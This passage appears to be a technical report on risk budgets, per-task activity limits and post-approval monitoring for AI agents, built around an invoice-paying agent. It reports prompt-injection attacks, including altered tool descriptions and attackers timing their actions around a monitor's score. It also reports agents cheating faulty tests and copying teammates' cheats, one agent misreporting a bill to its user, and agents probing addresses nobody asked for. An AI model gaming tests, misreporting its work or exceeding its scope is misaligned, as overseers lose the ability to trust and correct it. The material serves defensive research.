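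The system must charge the budget before the agent acts. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a procedure in which ordinary code prices the proposed action, reserves that amount, and then lets the action go ahead. Reserving is a single indivisible step, so two agents can't both spend the last $5,200. The reservation is valid only for that exact action, and only while the records behind the price remain unchanged. If a supplier's bank details change after the system prices a payment, the system must price it again.

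Mohammadi also simulated a cheaper arrangement, a circuit breaker that stops all agents once their observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended 3% over the limit when the breaker received loss data immediately, but reached 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived 50 time steps late. The invoice company might not hear about a forged payment for weeks, until the real supplier asks for its money.

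If the agent cancels a payment before sending it, the system releases the reserved amount. Refunding the budget for a completed payment is harder. Mohammadi would do so after a successful recovery, but the simulation doesn't include refunds. Chen gives no immediate refund but records the difference between reserves and actual losses, which could help set later prices. The invoice company could refund the budget charge once the supplier confirms, on the phone number already on file, that the money has arrived.

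Finally, the company has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. Chen assigns a safer substitute to each type of action. For a database update, the system records what would have changed, and for a large payment, it prepares a draft for a person to approve. Mohammadi would charge actions that a person approves to a separate, audited allowance, so that approvals don't enlarge the ordinary budget unnoticed.

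An attacker may try to use up the budget on purpose, a form of denial of service that Molloy and colleagues warned about. In the company's case, nine forged bills would make every genuine supplier with a new account wait until the next day. A separate, smaller limit for each supplier would help.

A budget also can't replace a hard limit on an action that must never happen. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs of agents working on a database, where deleting a table used about 6,400 budget units. With a budget of 6,250 units per run, no agent carried out a destructive action, and the average loss was about $227. With 6,500 units, agents did so in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947, not far below the roughly $1,075 lost with no budget.

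### Which risks can be added

The company can add up the charges in its ledger even when failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. This is called the union bound. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely versions of tomorrow, and each payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. Each payment then goes wrong in one version. With ten payments, at least one goes wrong in at most ten versions, and in fewer if several go wrong in the same version.

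Expected losses also add up without any assumption of independence, and their sum is exact. If the expected loss is $200 a day, the chance of losing $10,000 or more in a day is at most 2%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above $200.

Percentiles don't have this protection. The table is for 20 payments, each with a 4% chance of losing $10,000.

| | Sum over the 20 payments | Total if failures are independent | Total if all fail together |
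|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 80% | 56% | 4% |
| Expected loss | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 95th percentile of the loss | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | $160,000 | about $30,000 | $160,000 |

The 95th percentile of the loss on a single payment is zero, because the company loses nothing 96% of the time. A ledger that deducted this percentile for each payment would let all 20 through without using any of the budget, although the company would have a better than even chance of losing money if failures were independent. If all the payments failed together, the 95th percentile of the total would also be zero, despite a 4% chance of losing $200,000. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, avoids both problems, since the sum of the individual payments' shortfalls is never less than the shortfall for the whole group. Mohammadi acknowledges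 this weakness of percentiles but chose them because operators know them and they take little compute to simulate.

Chen keeps percentiles but makes each one stricter. To be 95% sure that its total reserve covers the total loss from ten payments, the company divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the payments, so each reserve must cover its own loss with 99.5% probability. By the union bound, the chance that any reserve is too small is then at most 5%, however the losses are related. With the recovery rates from Mohammadi's simulation, the charge would rise from 52% to about 69% of a payment's value, and the daily budget would cover seven $10,000 payments instead of nine.

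The guarantee still depends on each reserve being right for its own payment, and it weakens over long periods. The invoice agent handles 50,000 tasks a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, so the chances add up to 500%. That total is useless as a limit on the probability of an error, which can't exceed 100% anyway, but it still gives the expected number of errors, which is five.

### Counting what an agent does

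Du and colleagues published RATION, a system that budgets an agent's activity within a single task, in October 2026. Before the task starts, a language model turns the user's request into rules. It sees only that request and other information the system trusts. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against five kinds of rules:

| Rule | Source | Example | If a call breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
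| Allowed values | user's request | email only this address | block |
| Limit per action | user's request | at most $200 per transfer | block |
| Limit on a total | user's request | at most three emails | block |
| Allowed tools | earlier tasks of the same kind | calendar tools for scheduling | block |
| Usual amount of activity | earlier tasks of the same kind | number of tool calls | hold the call and ask the agent to reconsider |

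RATION measures the usual amount of activity by counting total tool calls, tool calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens used. It sets the threshold for each count at the 95th percentile of earlier attack-free runs. About one attack-free run in 20 will therefore exceed any given threshold, which would mean about ten invoices a day for the invoice agent.

After each intervention, RATION raises the threshold by half so that it doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity. A threshold of ten calls becomes 15, then 22.5, and after six interventions it is more than 11 times its original value. These thresholds can make an agent reconsider, but they don't stop it if it decides to continue.

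Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. On the hardest, DTap, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more of the user tasks under attack, 69.1% compared with 65.7%. On the others, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. A defense that only removed tools lowered the attack success rate on DTap further, to 11.2%, but its agents completed only 27.3% of the tasks.

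To find out which rules mattered, the researchers switched them on in stages. These are the attack success rates for DTap's telecom tasks and for AgentDyn, another of the four benchmarks:

| Rules in force | DTap telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Allowed values and limits per action | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| The same, plus limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| The same, plus allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
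| The same, plus usual amount of activity | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Only the limits on totals and the usual amount of activity work like a budget. Added in this order, they account for about a third of the improvement on AgentDyn and 7% of it on the telecom tasks. Most of the benefit came from judging calls one at a time, so these results are better evidence for RATION as a whole than for risk budgets.

RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, a web page the user had asked for was missing. In 83.3% of runs, the unprotected agent did something unsafe to get around the problem, such as probing addresses the user hadn't mentioned. The best of the other defenses reduced this to 25.0%, and RATION reduced it to zero.

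Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could run the agent up to 200 times per task raised their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successes in these attacks came from altering the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION trusts. When the researchers restored the correct descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%.

Counting calls doesn't measure how much money they move. A $50 payment and a $10,000 payment each count as one state-changing call, unless the user's request happens to mention an amount. A forger needs only one payment, which would look ordinary because the invoice agent normally makes one payment per invoice. RATION also doesn't check what the agent tells the user. In one successful attack, the agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89 and then reported it as $80.00. Du and colleagues recommend adding quantities suited to each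 business, and for the invoice company the obvious one is dollars.

RATION also starts a new count for each task. If a forger sends 20 invoices, the agent handles them as 20 tasks, none of them unusual.

### One ledger for many agents

The irreversibility budget, which Mohammadi proposed in September 2026, keeps a running total, across tasks and agents, of the loss likely to remain after the owner has undone what it can. A final transfer therefore uses more of the budget than an order the buyer can still cancel. Trusted software decides the type of each action from the tool and the request itself, so the agent can't reduce the amount counted by calling a payment refundable. The software counts an action it doesn't recognize at the highest rate that might apply.

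Each action counts against several ledgers at once, such as those of the agent, its department and the whole company. The system reserves the action's charge only if every ledger has room for it. It confirms the charge when the action is complete, or releases it if the agent cancels.

Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. For a twentieth of the day, news of rising prices made every agent 100 times as likely to buy. Each order stayed within its agent's limits and passed the usual checks. Without a shared ledger, the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The problem grew with the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the daily limit, while 1,000 exceeded it 48-fold, a loss of about $12 million.

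With the ledger, losses stayed within the limit in every run and averaged about 48% of it, regardless of the number of agents. The ledger charged 52% of each order's value, but agents lost only 25% on average, so when the ledger was full, actual losses were about half the limit. Splitting orders didn't help attackers much. When they split $1.5 million in transfers into small orders, every order passed the separate checks, but the ledger stopped the attackers at $459,000.

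This safety meant losing business. The ledger let through all routine orders before the burst but only 14% of those during it. Once the budget was gone, even routine orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but losses then exceeded the original limit in up to 33% of runs.

The ledger succeeded in the simulation partly because Mohammadi calculated the charges from the same distribution that generated the losses. A real company would have to estimate the charges. When they were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Charges four times too high were safe but allowed only 5% of the proposed business. Mohammadi recommends erring on the high side because that mistake is easier to notice. People complain when the system refuses their orders.

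### Failures that come together

Setting the charge for each action is hardest when one event affects many actions, which Mohammadi calls the central open problem. In another version of the simulation, the burst of buying also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed no problem. Raising the charges as soon as the burst began would have fixed this, but a delay of five time steps still left 39% of runs over the limit, and a delay of ten was no better than never raising them.

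The invoice company has the same weakness. If its nine payments of $10,000 are unrelated and it recovers 75% of each on average, it would lose about $22,500 even if all nine were bad. If they all went to one forger and the company recovered only a quarter of the money, it would lose $67,500, which is more than the $46,800 charged in the ledger.

Agents' actions often have a shared cause. Mohammadi examined public records of agents that encountered the same planted instruction while working on different tasks for their users. On average, an instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same type of action, such as sending a message or making a payment.

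Agents can also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They could report the test, accept a failure, or cheat by writing code that tricked the test, which their instructions forbade. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' work. The share that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

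Suppose ten invoice agents share a log of finished payments, and each has a 4% chance per day of skipping the check against the company's orders. If the agents act independently, the chance that five or more skip it on the same day is about 1 in 46,000. Now suppose one agent works first. If it skips the check and the payment goes through, each of the others has a 94% chance of copying it. The chance that five or more skip the check is then about 1 in 25. The chance of at least one failure is 34% in both cases, so a budget that covers only this chance would treat them as equally risky. Risk estimates based on tests of single agents would also be too low, because each of the nine followers skips the check on 7.6% of days instead of 4%.

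Catching a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer in one of Vaid's experiments approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the share of cheaters was 12% when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they said nothing.

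The 94% figure does not apply to every group of agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that agents couldn't pass honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Still, the experiments show that a failure rate measured on one agent can be far too low for the same model in a team. The company should therefore count all agents that share a log, a model or a source of instructions against the same risk budget, and calculate their risk as if they will fail together.

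### Whether the numbers are worth having

Skeptics object that nobody knows these probabilities, so a risk budget presents guesses as precise figures. The company's 1 in 200 chance of forgery and its 52% charge are both guesses of this kind. Molloy and colleagues reply that every access control system depends on guesses about which transactions are risky. Cheng and colleagues had made the same point about security clearances, which don't guarantee how anyone will behave. They wrote that most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances.

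The reply is right about ordinary permissions. When the company lets its agent pay any listed supplier up to $10,000, it is guessing that the danger is acceptable, whether it has known the supplier for ten years or added it yesterday. Writing down a probability for each supplier lets people debate those guesses.

But Molloy and colleagues also say that limiting the number of tokens puts a numerical bound on the damage even if the risk calculations are inaccurate. That is true only if one measures damage in tokens. Mohammadi distinguishes a limit on recorded charges, which the ledger can guarantee, from a limit on actual losses, which depends on correct prices. A manager who sees that the company has spent $46,800 of a $50,000 budget could easily think that actual losses can't exceed $50,000.

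The company can avoid most of the guesswork by charging each payment at its full value. A budget of $50,000 then covers five payments of $10,000, and the company can't lose more than that on them in a day, however likely forgery is and however the payments are connected. An ordinary day has only two such payments, so the stricter rule would seldom block legitimate ones. Estimated prices are more useful when full-value charges would block a lot of legitimate business. In Mohammadi's simulation of a mix of refundable and final orders, pricing by type allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on full value.

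When the company does rely on an estimate, it can check whether a different guess would change its decision. If the chance of forgery were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 200, the expected loss on a $10,000 payment would be $500, and the company might prefer to phone every supplier with a new account. It can also compare the estimate with the number of forgeries that occur. At two payments a day, it makes 500 a year, and two or three of them should turn out to be forged if the guess of 1 in 200 is right. If ten are forged, either the guess was too low or one forger was responsible for several of them.

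## Monitoring the agent after approval

Suppose the agent gets through 29,956 test invoices without a failure, and the company lets it pay suppliers unsupervised. The test bounds the agent's failure rate only for the agent, invoices and attackers as they were at the time. Within a year, the model's provider may release a new version, an engineer may reword the prompt or add a tool, the company may start buying from abroad, and forgers may learn which emails fool the agent. After changes like these, the company doesn't know how much of its old evidence still applies, although the changes alone don't show that the agent has become dangerous.

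### Assessing a change from recorded runs

When the company makes a change itself, it can estimate the effect beforehand. Suppose a second model scores the risk of every tool call the agent proposes, from 0 to 1. So far the company has only recorded the scores, but now it wants to end a task as soon as a call scores above 0.94. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a company can learn about such a change from its logs. The method replays each recorded task up to the point where the new rule would first have made a difference.

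If no call in a recorded task scored above 0.94, the rule would not have changed the result. If one did, the rule would have ended the task at that call. The company decides in advance how to count a stopped task, for instance as unfinished work with no further losses. But if the rule instead refuses the call and lets the agent try something else, the log can't show what the agent would have done next, because no recorded task includes a refusal.

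Suppose 200 of 10,000 recorded tasks contain a call that scored above 0.94, and one of the other 9,800 ended in a wrong payment. If the new rule ends a task when it refuses a call, and nothing had gone wrong in the 200 tasks before the high score, the failure rate would have been 0.01%. If the rule lets the agent retry, any number of the 200 could go wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 2.01%. To narrow this range, the company can restore each of the 200 tasks to its state just before the high-scoring call, refuse the call, and let the agent continue with a dummy payment service.

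Zhao and colleagues tested this on an agent that ran commands on an isolated computer, where harm meant violating a restriction such as a ban on network access. They had 7,200 recorded runs and wanted to assess two gates, which are rules that refuse risky commands and allow retries. They would approve a gate only if they could be confident that harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and that the agent still completed enough tasks.

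| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from recorded runs alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after reruns from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The recorded runs weren't enough to decide whether to approve either gate. With the reruns, the researchers rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, and the live runs led to the same decisions. Counting every refusal as the end of the run would have put gate 1 at 24.45%, low enough that they would have approved it by mistake. Given the existing log, the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions.

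The contents of the log can matter more than its length. For a gate that ends runs, the proven upper bound on harm was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step, but 15.9% when it recorded only whether harm had occurred. Without the timing, nobody can tell whether the gate would have acted soon enough. The invoice company should therefore record which call changed a bank account or sent money, and when.

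The replay assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule. When Zhao and colleagues used the agent's prompt to tell it about a gate, more runs ended early than the replay had predicted. The starting state also affects the measured rate of harm. An agent that took over unfinished work from another agent caused harm in 11.5% of real handovers. The rate was 17.8% in tests that began with a clean workspace and about 12% in tests that began from the saved handover state.

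A new model is the hardest change to assess by replaying recorded inputs. The original model reproduced all 99 runs when given those inputs, but a new model reproduced none. A company that switches models should expect to test the new one from the beginning.

### Why approval has to be revocable

Even if an agent never changes, a perfect test cannot bound the later harm from an attacker who can hold back until the test ends. Singh (2026) proved this in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* for any finite assessment that approves safe systems.

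The company therefore has to keep observing the agent after approving it and be able to withdraw that approval. Regulators have reached a similar view. As Singh notes, Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up monitoring for them once they are on the market. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice" because AI systems behave in variable and unpredictable ways. There is less agreement on how to do it. In the NIST report *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods.

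### A score that can be checked at any time

An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out. If the company recalculated the interval every day and withdrew approval as soon as the whole interval lay above the planned rate, each check would be another chance to withdraw approval because of bad luck rather than a real change.

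*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured how often repeated testing leads to a false positive, using simulated surveys where the factor under study had no effect. A researcher who ran an ordinary 5% test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, wrongly found an effect at some point in about 35% of the surveys. With a test designed for repeated checking, the share stayed below 5%.

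A likelihood-ratio score solves the problem for the invoice agent. Let p₀ be the planned failure rate, 1 in 10,000, and let r be a worse rate that the company wants to detect, say 1 in 1,000. The score starts at 1. After each task, the company multiplies it by the probability of the result under r, divided by its probability under p₀:

- after a wrong payment, by r / p₀ = 10
- after a correct payment, by (1 − r) / (1 − p₀) ≈ 0.9991

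If the true rate is p₀, the average multiplier is 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, since a higher chance would make the average outcome worth more than $1. This result is Ville's inequality. If the company raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often it checks the score. This limit holds even if tasks aren't independent, as long as the chance of a wrong payment never rises above p₀, whatever happened on earlier tasks.

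A bad first week might look like this:

| Tasks completed | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.00 |
| 400 | every payment correct | 0.70 |
| 401 | wrong payment | 6.98 |
| 1,000 | no further errors | 4.07 |
| 1,001 | another wrong payment | 40.7 |

The score passes 20 at the second wrong payment, and the company withdraws approval. An agent that met its target would have about a 1 in 200 chance of making two wrong payments in its first 1,001 tasks.

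*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) estimates the time to an alarm by dividing ln 20 by the average growth per step in the logarithm of the score. If the agent's true failure rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the logarithm would grow by about 0.0014 per task. The alarm would then take at least 2,100 tasks on average, or more than ten working days.

A score designed for one rate can miss others. At 3 wrong payments per 10,000 tasks, three times the plan, this score tends to fall, so the company might never get an alarm. The company can keep separate scores for rates of 3, 10 and 30 in 10,000 and raise the alarm when their average reaches 20. The average is also a fair game, so the 5% limit still holds. In the week above, the average would reach 32.5 at the second wrong payment. At a steady rate of 3 in 10,000, it would still take about 160 working days to reach 20, because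 the evidence builds slowly. Over that time the agent would make about ten wrong payments where the company expected three.

Singh averages many more alternatives, spread evenly up to 100%. This ensures that, for any attacker, the number of violations above the planned rate grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of tasks. That guarantee is too loose for an agent with such a low planned rate. It would permit about 7,900 excess wrong payments over a year of 50,000 invoices. After the bad first week, Singh's score would be only about 0.2. The company is better off with a few alternatives near its target.

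The company also has to learn about wrong payments in time. A supplier may not complain for weeks, and until then the payment counts as correct in the score. Checking a random 20 payments a day by hand would give prompt results but only a tenth of the data, so an alarm would take about ten times as long. The company can keep a second score for something it observes immediately, such as how often the payment checker blocks the agent's proposals, and take the planned rate from the test period.

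### What withdrawal achieves and costs

Singh tested monitoring with an AI attacker that planted instructions in the material a simulated banking agent read. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and saw its current score before each task. The planned violation rate was 5%, and an alarm ended the run permanently. Each result is an average over 48 runs of up to 24 tasks.

| | Violations per run | Tasks done per run | Runs ended by the monitor |
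|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0 |
| Score for a single worse rate | 4.71 | 16.69 | 38 |
| Average over many worse rates | 3.81 | 12.21 | 45 |

The averaged score cut violations by 68%, but the agent also did only half its work. If the attacker had behaved as before, halving the work would by itself have reduced violations to about six per run. The rest of the reduction probably came from the attacker being more cautious, as the attacker targeted 68% of tasks instead of 99%. Neither score produced a false alarm in 48 runs without attacks.

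Monitoring helps much less when there is little time to react. When Singh applied the averaged score to recorded runs of only four tasks, it would have prevented 0.44 of the 2.00 violations per run. In the invoice company example, a single error takes the score to about 7, so a forger who needs only one payment could succeed before the score reacted. The company has to rely on hard limits to stop that payment.

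### Predicting trouble within a run

An alarm that responds to completed tasks always comes after some harm, so other monitors try to recognize a bad run while it is under way. One such monitor, E-valuator, applies the likelihood ratio to a single run. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), it has a model grade the run after every step, then compares how likely those grades are in failed runs and in successful ones. An alarm threshold of 20 would again limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, but only if the developers know both distributions of grades exactly. In practice, developers estimate the distributions from past runs, which weakens the guarantee.

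*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a run will stay safe from its current point. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

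For the invoice agent, a chain with three states might have these probabilities for each tool call:

| Current state | Next: routine | Next: obstructed | Next: wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Obstructed | 50% | 49% | 1% |

A run is "obstructed" when something about the invoice doesn't match the company's records. A run that reaches "wrong payment" stays there. An obstructed run has a 99% chance of staying safe with one call left, 98.51% with two (50% × 100% + 49% × 99%), and 98.26% with three. A routine run with three calls left has a 99.98% chance. If the threshold is 99%, the monitor intervenes when a run becomes obstructed with at least two calls left, before any money has moved.

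Wang and colleagues tried ProbGuard on a simulated household agent. When ProbGuard predicted danger, it either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent preserved most of its usefulness and prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs. Stopping the agent at the same threshold was much safer, but it then completed almost no work. A warning would be a poor defense once a forged email has misled the invoice agent, so the monitor should hold the payment for the finance manager.

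In tests with driving software that doesn't use a language model, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in one scenario it warned only 0.01 seconds ahead. At 70%, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, which makes that setting useless.

The probabilities are rough. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, whereas certifying a household chain to within ten percentage points would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. To avoid treating unseen events as impossible, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every permitted transition in the household chains. If 30 visits to the obstructed state included no wrong payment, ProbGuard would estimate the probability of one at 1/33, or about 3%, which is three times the true rate in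 the example. Few researchers have tried this approach, and ProbGuard was the only study of probabilistic safety in the survey by Dantas and colleagues.

### When the states hide the difference

More data doesn't help if the expert has chosen the wrong states. The "obstructed" state includes both invoices with a mistyped order number and invoices that ask for payment to a new account. Suppose requests for a new account make up 5% of visits to that state and lead to a wrong payment 20% of the time, while typing errors never do. The chain records the average, 1%, for both. With a threshold of 99%, the monitor treats 19 harmless invoices the same way as each dangerous one. With a threshold of 98%, it lets them all through, including those with a 20% chance of a wrong payment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this kind of mistake.

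The company could split the state in two, but it has to know which difference matters. *SafetyDrift* (2026) builds its states from the data an agent has seen, the tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. In its results, only some types of task had a sharp point after which a violation became very likely. A chain learned from ordinary invoices may therefore be wrong for refunds.

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) avoid the problem of lost history by letting a rule consider the whole path so far. Each policy is a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what other agents have done, and returns the probability of a violation. For example, a policy could return 1 if the agent proposes to pay a supplier whose account has changed since the last payment and nobody has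 recorded a phone call to the supplier. Because the record is shared, the policy still works if a different agent changed the account.

A hand-written policy needs no training data, and an auditor can rerun it and get the same answer. But it catches only what its author thought of, while a Markov chain can reveal that an apparently harmless state often precedes trouble. The two work well together, with policies to catch known dangers and a chain to help find new ones.

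The numbers here also call for caution. Kaptein and colleagues combine policies as if they were independent, so 20 policies that each return 5% give a total of 64%. The system may therefore block an action even when every individual policy returns a low number. They report no experiments, and the numbers in their own software express severity, not measured probabilities. They recommend that companies first run new policies without enforcing them, to see what the policies would have blocked.

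### What to log and when to withdraw approval

All these methods depend on records that the company has to plan before it needs them. For each task, it should keep:

- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policies, and any random seed
- everything the agent read, and each tool call it proposed, with the time and risk score
- the checker's or manager's decision, and what the call actually did
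- a saved copy of the task's state before each high-scoring call, so that engineers can rerun it

These records contain bank details and private emails. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the decisions and scores widely available to auditors, and restricting the contents to people investigating an incident.

The company should also decide in advance which events end the agent's approval, because a manager who depends on the agent will be tempted to explain them away.

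| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A violation that a hard limit should have made impossible | stop the agent and find the gap |
| The score reaches 20 | the manager approves every payment until engineers find the cause |
| The model, prompt or tools change | approval lapses until the company has assessed the change |
| The monitor or the log stops working | the payment service refuses the agent's requests |

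Kaptein and colleagues detect changes by computing a hash of the agent's definition when the company registers it and checking it at the start of each task. This catches an edited prompt or an added tool, but not a model update that the provider releases under the same name. The company can ask for a fixed version of the model and send it the same test invoices every night to see whether its answers change.

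After a change, the company can still use the old records, but it can't simply add new results to the old total. If it has only added a rule that ends tasks, it can replay the log. If the agent can continue after a refusal, the company needs to rerun tasks from saved states. If the model is new or the prompt is substantially different, the company needs to restart its count of clean trials from zero, but it can use the old invoices as test cases, including every one that an earlier version got wrong. Meanwhile, the agent can prepare payments for the manager to approve, and the company can count these proposals as evidence.

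The company starts a new score at 1 each time it approves the agent again. It must choose the planned rate and the worse rates before the first task, because choosing them in response to results would void the guarantee. Each new score has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so a company that restarts the score monthly should expect up to one false alarm every 20 months.
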